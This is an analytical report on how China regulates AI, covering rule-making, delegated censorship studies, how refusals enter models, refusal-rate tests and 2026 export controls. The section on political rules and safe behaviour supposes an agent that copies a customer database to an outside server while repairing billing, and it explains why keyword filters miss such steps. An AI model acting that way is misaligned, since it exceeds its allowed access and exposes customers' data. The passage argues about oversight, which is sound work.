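The top leaders rarely get into the detail of these rules, which leaves other people room to shape them. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a process that starts when a new product or a scandal creates a problem. Party ideology determines how officials see the problem. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue about solutions, and the ministries turn some of these into regulations. Ideas often move back and forth between these stages.

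Sheehan's best example is the rules on delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the algorithms of two delivery companies set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, and that some riders had died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In August 2021 the CAC's draft regulation on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers whose schedules and pay are set by an algorithm. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that this requirement was included because of the article. The state was much less tolerant of the riders themselves, and police detained leaders of their strikes.

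Companies have also influenced the wording of regulations. In 2020, while officials were preparing to regulate "deepfakes", Tencent's research institute published a report recommending the more neutral term "deep synthesis". The term had never appeared in state media, but less than two years later the CAC used it in the title of its draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. He thinks the report may have partly backfired, because Tencent had defined deep synthesis broadly to show how useful the technology was, and the regulation then covered everything in the definition, including AI-written text.

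Ministries add their own clauses. A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only in the final version of the recommendation rules, which the competition regulator had by then agreed to co-sign. This resembles the bargaining that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described in the 1980s, but here one agency wrote the draft and chose whom to consult. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and some of them write parts of the text. One of these experts pointed officials to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used, which may have helped inspire the Chinese register.

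The CAC needs this help. When its officials first met ByteDance about the register, they understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff had to explain it with metaphors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites. Developers also helped to draft the national standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are on the list of drafting organisations, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The developers' engineers know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that their own models can pass, and the standard probably reflects both.

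Public debate can also soften a rule. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was much less restrictive. The leadership wanted a strong AI industry as well as control over what chatbots say, so part of the state already wanted what the critics were asking for.

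### Enforcement and liability

Once a service is public, enforcement often comes in campaigns. The authorities said in 2025 that they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months, according to the *Journal* report on Slashdot. In February 2026 the CAC acted against people spreading unlabelled false information made with AI, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The firm also reports that the CAC began another campaign in April, against misuse of AI applications, and announced the results of the first phase on 6 July.

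These campaigns show that officials enforce rules about content that people can see, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the system. A count of deleted posts measures how hard officials worked, not how many bad posts remained. To find out whether a company faked a test or skipped the reassessment after an update, an inspector would have to examine the company's records or test the model again.

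Responsibility falls mainly on the provider. The generative AI rules treat the company as the producer of what its chatbot generates, so it cannot simply blame the user. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that fails to file can be fined or have its service removed, and in extreme cases the responsible individuals can face criminal liability. Because the filing names those individuals, they have a personal reason to delay a doubtful launch, although their employer may give them a stronger reason to hurry.

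Courts can also make a company pay for harm to others. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an AI website to pay 10,000 yuan because its service had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The operator had used another company's model, but the court held it responsible partly because it had no complaints channel and had not warned users about the risk of infringement. The national standard now requires both the channel and the warning. For ByteDance, losing a filing number would be far more serious than paying damages of that size.

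### A general AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature. Chinese scholars expected the law to combine the separate regulations, but more than three years later China still has no comprehensive AI law. Such a law may have become less urgent as the separate rules accumulated, and lawyers at Han Kun wrote in April 2026 that the regulatory system had basically taken shape.

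Separate rules suit the CAC, which can write a new one when a product worries it and fix the mistakes of earlier rules as it does so. They also leave gaps in what is covered. A general law could cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, or give one body the authority to stop their development. But legislators could also keep the present exemption for these models and regulate only what reaches the public.

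AI agents make the gap more important because they can take several steps and change another computer system before anyone reviews the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policies in seven countries and the European Union, and notes that existing rules often do not directly address who may authorise an agent, monitor it or intervene. China's filing system at least requires a named person to answer for a public service, but approving a chatbot once, based on a few thousand questions, is very different from supervising an agent while it works.

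## How censorship is delegated to companies and enters AI models

China held websites liable for what their users posted long before the filing rules made developers liable for what their chatbots write. The state makes companies responsible for content, and the companies do the censoring. Political scientists, including Sun and Zhao in *Delegated Censorship* (2022), call this delegated censorship. Researchers have measured it better than any other part of the system because they can count deleted posts and questions that chatbots refuse to answer.

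### Why companies hire censors

In 2011, after the revolt in Tunisia, social media sites in China blocked the words "jasmine", "Egypt" and "Tunisia" in response to talk of a Chinese "Jasmine Revolution". Officials had sent directives, but China Books Review (2026) reports that they kept no central list of banned words. Each company compiled its own list and risked a fine, suspension or closure if it missed something. The authorities had already shut Fanfou, China's first microblogging site, for 16 months after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang in 2009.

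Vague rules make a company more cautious than clear ones would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaving up a forbidden post costs a company 100 times as much as deleting a harmless one. The company should then delete any post with more than about a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. Far more harmless posts carry that much risk under a vague rule than under a clear one. Competition gives companies a reason to delete less, because users who dislike heavy censorship can move to a rival site. If that makes each needless deletion five times as costly, the company can tolerate a risk of nearly 5 percent.

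### What the censors delete

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts wrote software that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors reached them. They then checked which posts had disappeared. In the first half of 2011 they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Later rounds brought the total to 11.4 million. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts, mostly within a day.

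The three political scientists then looked for sudden bursts of discussion and traced each of the 87 they found to an event. When the event involved protest or might lead to it, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Censors deleted posts about protests whether they supported the government or attacked it, but mostly left harsh criticism of leaders alone. They also censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

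That earlier study could not detect posts that a site had blocked before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided this problem by writing posts themselves. They submitted 1,200 unique posts to 100 sites in three rounds between April and July 2013. They randomly chose which accounts would write about a protest or similar event and which would support or criticise the government. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticising the government made no clear difference.

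Two-thirds of the sites used software to hold back at least some posts for review. The software caught 40 percent of the team's posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were lost at this stage. Yet the software did little to achieve the government's apparent aims. It worked mainly by matching keywords, and it held back posts supporting the government slightly more often than posts criticizing it. Human censors, who read posts afterwards, were mainly responsible for finding the ones about protests.

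Both studies judged posts by their content. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) found that social media companies also report selected users to the government, and that control often depends more on who is posting than on what they write. The 2014 team used new accounts with no followers, and censors might have treated the same complaint very differently if it had come from someone with a million readers.

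### A website built to be censored

The 2014 team also set up its own Chinese social media site, closed to the public. It bought a web address, rented server space and installed one of the country's most popular forum programs. The program came with all censorship switched off, but the owner could hold back posts by keyword, user or internet address, ban posting at certain hours, and delete posts in bulk. The suppliers' support staff advised the team on which settings would satisfy officials and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors in all.

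The state let each site choose its own censorship methods, perhaps so that companies would compete to invent better ones. People in the business were also very unsure what the government required, especially at small sites with few official connections. King and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may be a means of control, since it is easier to keep people away from a fuzzy line than from a clear one.

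Government-owned sites held back the largest share of posts and private sites the smallest. King and colleagues attribute this to personal liability. A government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose his job at once, but officials usually cannot dismiss a private company's employee directly. The explanation is plausible, though private sites also risked losing more users by delaying posts.

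The market for censorship tools has since shifted to AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship systems to smaller companies. AI now does much of the censoring, but more than 100 job advertisements that the researchers read show that companies still want people to supply political and cultural judgement.

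### Orders that Weibo did not follow

Leaked records from Sina Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, show how government orders reached its censors. A former employee gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) several hundred pages of instructions issued to censors from 2011 to 2014, which CPJ described in *The business of censorship* (2016). Sina, Weibo's parent company, declined to verify the records. Government agencies sent orders to a specialist in government relations at Sina, often through messaging apps. The specialist passed them to managers, who wrote instructions for each shift of a team of about 150 censors. Some orders named the posts and accounts to remove, while others were vague guidelines the specialist brought back from official meetings.

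Weibo's managers adjusted the orders to keep users posting. In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* protested that their new year editorial had been rewritten to praise the Party. The managers told censors to remove posts demanding the resignation of the provincial propaganda chief, but to leave ordinary negative posts alone. The next day they told censors not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a competing service. The managers were much stricter about Xinjiang. After an attack on a police station there in 2011, they told censors to remove any post criticising the police or ethnic policy, and warned that the police were watching.

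*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller 2018) classifies leaked company documents and finds that Weibo did not follow 16 percent of government directives. Miller attributes the disobedience to Sina's fear of censoring more strictly than Tencent, and finds that divisions within the state increased it. A company that follows 84 percent of its orders, even when doing so drives users away, is under fairly strong control. But the figure counts trivial and serious orders equally, and the Xinjiang instructions suggest that Weibo disobeyed only on matters where it was unlikely to be punished.

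Individual censors had some discretion too. For four months in 2013, Weibo censor Liu Lipeng deleted almost nothing, according to Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor*. He let three or four thousand posts accumulate, then released them all with one click. The workload may have made this hard to notice. Former censors told Reuters in 2013 that the department processed about 3 million posts a day. If all 150 censors worked a 12-hour shift every day, each would have had about two seconds per post.

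### Three places to censor a model

Developers have good reason to allow their chatbots less criticism than websites allowed their users. Weibo could tolerate a user's complaint about a corrupt official, and King and colleagues think such complaints help the leadership by showing which officials anger people. If a chatbot criticises the same official, the leadership learns nothing about public opinion, and the company is responsible for what the chatbot said.

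*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how methods for making AI safer can also serve censors, compares three stages at which a developer can restrict a model. The earliest is the choice of training text. Chinese companies filter out material that breaks political rules, and under the national standard they are to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or undesirable. The *People's Daily* has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources. A model cannot repeat a fact that was missing from its training text unless a user supplies it, but changing the training text of a finished model means training it again at great expense.

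The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of good answers, which can include polite refusals and the official line on Taiwan. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the CAC wanted companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, but its effects are shallower, and anyone with the weights can train some of them away.

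At the last stage, when the service is running, the company can add hidden instructions and separate programs that check each question and answer. In 2024 *Financial Times* reporters watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi before a refusal replaced it. Such filters are cheap, and engineers can update them within minutes of a new order. But engineers still have to anticipate how users will disguise a forbidden subject, a task that Chinese engineers compared to Whac-a-Mole. When a user asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi, it ended the conversation.

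### Running the same model somewhere else

Open weights let researchers work out which of these stages produced a refusal, because an independent host can run the model without any filters the developer has added to its own service. If the model answers a question on the independent host but not on the developer's service, the filters caused the refusal. If it refuses on both, the refusal probably comes from the weights, and so from the training text or the fine-tuning.

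Ryan and colleagues ran this comparison with 200 photographs, most of them related to twelve sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and Tibetan independence. They asked each model in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning. They tested two of the Chinese models on their makers' services and also on American hosting services.

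| Model | Sensitive pictures answered on the maker's service | Answered on an American host |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3 VL | Under 30% | 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese, 65% in traditional Chinese |
| Zhipu's GLM 4.5V | None on Party leaders or Uyghur protests; under 30% on five other subjects | Nearly all, in every language |

Almost all of GLM's refusals therefore came from the service, while Qwen's came from both the service and the model itself. On the American host, Qwen nearly always wrote out its refusals, whereas Alibaba's service returned an error message about "inappropriate content". Alibaba's filters were also crude. Qwen answered every prompt in a comparison group on the American host but only 85 percent of them on Alibaba's service, even though the prompts were mainly about protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

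A model that answers may still leave things out. On American hosts, GLM and Qwen described pictures of Tiananmen but were much less likely than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini to use words such as "crackdown" or "reform". GLM answered once the filter was removed, but its answers still differed from those of foreign models. Answers also varied by language. Shown a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution when asked in English but warned against "the infiltration of cults" when asked in simplified Chinese.

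The method assumes that the two hosts run the same weights and that the American one adds no filters of its own. Researchers cannot always check this, so a refusal written by the model itself is better evidence of censorship in the model than an error message. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko 2026) cites research showing that some of the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to other models trained on its answers, which would not happen if the refusals came only from DeepSeek's filters.

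### How often models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan, who worked on both studies of deleted posts, and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each question 100 times. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

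| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan (2023) | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 3% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

Refusals clearly distinguish the Chinese models from the American ones, but inaccuracy does so much less well because Baichuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

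Asking a question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question but does not widen the range of topics tested. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year, so the results describe the early chatbots better than today's. The test also used the interface for programmers, and Pan and Xu found in manual trials that ordinary users may face further restrictions, as when Ernie Bot erased a whole conversation.

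In February 2026 Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about the island's status to 17 models, six of them Chinese, in both traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed if it avoided Beijing's stock phrases, did not evade the question and acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government.

| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
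| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These scores measure agreement with Taiwan's position as well as freedom from censorship, so a model that described the dispute without taking a side could fail. Ko also did most of the scoring himself. But a score of zero in both languages is hard to explain by neutrality alone, particularly for a model as capable as Qwen3 Max.

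The lower English scores differ too little from the Chinese ones to support Ko's inference that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi each differ by a single question, and a gap as wide as DeepSeek's would appear by chance at least one time in eight even if language made no difference. The gap may also arise because questions in traditional Chinese lead a model to draw on text from Taiwan. Pan and Xu found that models refused to answer more often in Chinese than in English. This is compatible with Ko's result, because a model that refuses less often in English has more chances to repeat the official line.

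### Text that censors had already cleaned

Some of these refusals may come from gaps that censors had left in the training text. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English, where Chinese censors have removed much less text. If censored text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like foreign ones in English. They refused somewhat less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

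Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Chinese search engines allow. The gap between the two groups of models was much narrower on these, so weak engineering or general caution cannot explain most of the gap on the sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. This hints that the rules contributed to the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain why it refused less often. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

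Refusals are better evidence of deliberate control than mistakes are. A model that has never read about Liu Xiaobo might well make up an answer, such as that he was a Japanese scientist. But if it refuses a question about him, either the model must have learned that the subject is forbidden or a filter must have detected it.

Censored text affects foreign models as well. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a classifier that could tell sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested. A study in *Nature* of how Chinese media affect AI examined more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. But comparing Chinese models with American ones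 may understate the total effect of censorship, because American models have absorbed some of it too.

### Political rules and safe behaviour

Developers can make models follow political rules fairly reliably, especially on services they run themselves, where a filter can block what training missed. This does not seem to have made the models much less capable. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early assessment, rated the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Chinese developers have since produced some of the strongest open models in the world.

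Political rules are unusually easy to enforce on a model. Officials can say at least roughly which subjects are forbidden, and a reviewer can see from the answer whether the model broke the rule. When in doubt, the model can refuse, and the company loses little if it refuses too often. On Weibo, a censor who missed a post could still delete it an hour later.

Few of these advantages apply to overseeing an AI agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing system, and the agent copies the customer database to an outside server because that makes testing easier. Engineers use each of these commands every day, and none contains a forbidden word. To stop the copying, a filter would have to recognize what the commands do together before the last one runs, because deleting the agent's messages afterwards would not bring the data back.

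## Control over selling AI companies and models abroad

The filing rules govern what a chatbot may say to the Chinese public, and they did not stop Manus, a Chinese start-up, from moving to Singapore in 2025 and agreeing to sell itself to Meta. Since then, officials have begun to treat AI companies, some of their executives and the weights of the best models as security assets whose loss to foreigners might endanger the country. The NDRC, which houses the office that reviews foreign investment, and the Commerce Ministry, which controls technology exports, are mainly responsible for protecting these assets.

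### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as analysing shares or planning a trip. The agent attracted great interest in spring 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) recounts what followed. Several Chinese ministries began investigating the deal less than two weeks after it became public. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

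The choice of office shows that Beijing treated the purchase as a foreign investment with security risks, but the authorities did not say which laws or regulations it violated, according to Williams in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen*. Manus was based in Singapore by then, so officials presumably thought that technology developed in China was still theirs to protect. 荣 takes the same view and describes the Singapore company as a shell for selling Chinese technology to an American giant, a practice critics call "Singapore washing".

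The authorities could put pressure on Manus's two founders more easily than on the company. Williams reports that they prevented the founders from leaving China, which probably did more to end the deal than any legal argument about a Singapore firm. This is firm evidence that China restricted two people's travel during a disputed sale, but it does not establish that China restricts travel by AI engineers in general.

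The order also came late, after Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore office. The parties could return money and shares, but Meta's engineers would still know whatever their new colleagues had told them. Han Shen Lin, a Shanghai-based consultant, told Reuters that Beijing had in effect declared Chinese AI talent and technology not for sale to American companies. One deal is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and it does not show how officials would treat a minority stake or a buyer from another country.

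### The meetings of summer 2026

While Manus was still unwinding the sale, officials were discussing a wider policy with the largest developers. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the talks began in June, and the Commerce Ministry led them with the NDRC taking part. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not decided anything at that point.

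Some of the ideas went beyond exports. Officials considered limiting the funding of AI start-ups and making the theft or leak of a company's model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that they also considered reviewing foreign acquisitions more closely, especially those of companies that make AI agents, and stopping foreign manufacturers from producing advanced chips designed by Chinese firms.

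The American government had taken a similar step on 12 June, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models days after their release, though it later lifted the restrictions. RANE rates Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding weaknesses in software. Chinese officials therefore had a domestic model with an ability Washington had treated as a security matter a few weeks earlier. Reports of closed meetings are better evidence of what officials were worried about than of what they intended to do.

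### The draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. "Core data" in the table is the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and "important data" is the class below it.

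| Technology | Proposed ban on export | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data | Models trained on important data, or that pass any one of three tests of size or ability |
| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set level of performance |
| Cyber tools | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
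| Computing | None | Design of AI chips, and fast links for large computing clusters |

A large model needs a licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten. A model can meet the parameter test but fall well short of the computing test, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters on each token of text. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computing threshold.

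According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft does not identify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A developer also has to decide whether the rules apply before it exports a model, and outsiders may not have ranked the model by then. Companies with a new model that is better than expected will often be the least sure whether the rules apply to them.

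The tests for agents are more detailed. An agent needs a licence if, for example, it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, dividing up the work with 80 percent accuracy and completing the steps with 90 percent success. An agent that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools, may also need one if it meets other reliability thresholds. The Commerce Ministry said the controls would help keep AI "under human control" (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). But the criteria measure only what an agent can do and where people use it, not whether people can stop it.

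Companies had a part in the wording. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that officials kept adjusting the technical entries over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions (*中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). The account has an interest in presenting the policy as reasonable, but the result is much milder than the toughest option raised in the summer, at least for models.

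### Selling access and handing over the model

The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who queries a model through a website or an API (an interface for other programs) receives answers but not the model's weights. 凤凰网 carried the ministry's explanation of which activities count as exports, and the table applies that explanation to a model that the draft would restrict but not ban.

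| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which may get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export, which apparently needs an ordinary licence |
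| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export with an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

In October, researchers at major laboratories were still asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the government prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while companies sell access abroad. This arrangement also lets a company close the accounts of criminals who misuse its model through the API, retrain the model or switch it off.

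On that reasoning, publishing the weights should be the hardest thing to get approved, but the draft makes it one of the easiest. A company installing a restricted model for a single foreign bank would face more scrutiny than one releasing the same model to everyone. This makes little sense as a safety measure but more sense as industrial policy, because open models win users and influence worldwide, while a private transfer might give one foreign rival an advantage.

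### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The catalogue entries, thresholds and automatic licences were all still proposals when public consultation closed on 15 November, but registration has been mandatory since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports that have begun but not finished. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property abroad, licences for foreign use, and any change that puts the technology under a foreign owner or controller. A company in Manus's position would now have to report a sale before completing it, if its technology was on the list and still counted as Chinese.

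On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, and with it the open release and overseas licensing of their models. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and some forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the registration.

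The announcement requires companies to give notice and does not describe officials deciding on each case, although some headlines called the registration an approval. Registration lets the two companies publish and license the registered models under the temporary rules. It did not open foreign markets to them, since people abroad were already using their models, and it is not a licence under the future catalogue. Officials who read the entry still learn of a planned release early enough to call the company, and few founders would ignore such a call after Manus.

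The information that companies must supply suits an ordinary sale better than an open release of a model's weights. According to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部), companies must mainly state the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Openly released weights have no single recipient or destination and usually no price. The main items do not include results of tests for dangerous abilities, so an official would have to ask for those separately.

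### Weights that nobody can recall

Requiring approval can prevent a release because the company holds the only authorised copies until then. After a release, Beijing would have to track down every copy. Suppose 20,000 people download a model on its first day and Beijing later persuades 99.9 percent of them to delete it. Twenty copies would remain, and any one of them could supply everybody else. The draft leaves technology that is already public outside the controls, which in effect reflects this difficulty.

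Officials would therefore have to recognise a danger before release, when they know least about the model. Users often find abilities that the developer missed, and they can add tools or training that the developer never tested. In a month, reviewers might catch a model that readily writes malicious code, but they would probably miss one that does so only after retraining, unless they tried the same retraining themselves. The automatic licence leaves little time for this, because the ministry promises that companies can export almost as soon as they report.

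Officials can still hold back the next model. This works fairly well for staying ahead of foreign competitors, because a model that nobody can update loses its commercial value within a year or two. It works less well against misuse, because a published model that can help someone run a scam or design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and its users have no reason to upgrade. Export rules are also unsuited to preventing misuse inside China, where people can download the same weights.

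### Promoting open models and fearing them

China's leaders have publicly committed to open models. Xi called for encouraging open source at the 2026 World AI Conference, and the Commerce Ministry says the automatic licences are meant to support open source. In November eight government departments issued a plan for trade in services that promotes selling cloud computing and large-model services abroad in a "steady and orderly" way. Because the plan is mostly about services, it supports selling access to models at least as much as publishing their weights.

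玉渊谭天 also argues that open weights improve safety. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets universities, small companies and governments look for faults that the developer missed. The account contrasts this with what it describes as an American belief that AI is safe only in a few hands. The argument about testing is good, but faults also have to be corrected, which is harder with open weights. A developer can correct a service for every user at once, but each person who holds a copy of an open model decides whether to install the correction.

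Other officials seem more worried. IANS's *Chinese govt fears open-source AI could undermine information control* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that Party officials fear advanced AI could help hackers, fraudsters and terrorists, get around censorship, and help make biological weapons. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, including its political ones. On this reading, the October draft is a first step that officials could tighten by replacing the automatic licence for open releases with an ordinary one.

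Rivalry with Washington is a simpler explanation for much of the policy. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the controls could be a response to Western restrictions. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, defended the catalogue in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. Officials could have either motive without thinking that the models are dangerous in themselves.

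So far the state has acted more like a promoter towards open releases. The first two companies known to have registered completed the process within a week, and MiniMax has since released M4 openly. But a state-linked account has good reason to announce successful registrations and no reason to disclose that officials discouraged a release. A company that gave in to such pressure could keep its weights private, sell access through its API and tell customers that this was a business decision.

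## AI as a threat to Party rule and as a tool of policing

The officials who drafted the export controls wanted to keep valuable AI in Chinese hands, but the Ministry of State Security (MSS) worries more about what China's enemies can do with AI. Its minister, Chen Yixin, described these worries in an article published in the CAC's journal on 13 September 2026 and republished by the financial news outlet Caixin that evening. Meanwhile, the police and the censors, who guard the Party against many of the same enemies, have been buying AI for their own use for more than a decade.

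### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen begins with eight points of guidance drawn from Xi's speeches. The first three, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), concern AI as a strategic industry, the policy for developing it and the values it should serve. In the second, innovation is the main driving force and security is the baseline. Chen also repeats phrases there about self-reliance and practical applications that Xi had used at a Politburo study session in April 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). A minister has to quote the leader, so these points reveal little about Chen's own opinions, except that he was not calling for AI development to slow down.

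He then describes six risks. The table follows the order of the Chinese text; its last column is an interpretation.

| Risk | Chen's main examples | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours cheaply | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
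| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mining data, and Chinese users giving secrets to foreign AI | Spies and careless users |
| Unequal development | Export bans and closed-source models | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions that nobody answers for | Often nobody in particular |
| War | AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran | Armies |

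Political security is the official term for protecting the Party's rule, the political system and the official ideology. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads the article as evidence that the Party fears most for its hold on politics. That may be right, but the order of the list is weak evidence for it. Party doctrine treats political security as the foundation of all other security, so a security minister would almost certainly list it first in any case.

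To show how exposed China is, Chen reports that more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI products by June 2026 and that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens. That is as many as 280,000 tokens per user per day, the length of several books. People cannot read and type that much, so a large share of the traffic must come from software that calls models automatically. Chen uses the figure to introduce a risk about rumours, but it is better evidence that AI already does a great deal of work without anyone reading the text as it is produced.

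Chen cites the two American models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not mention China's own use of AI in hacking.

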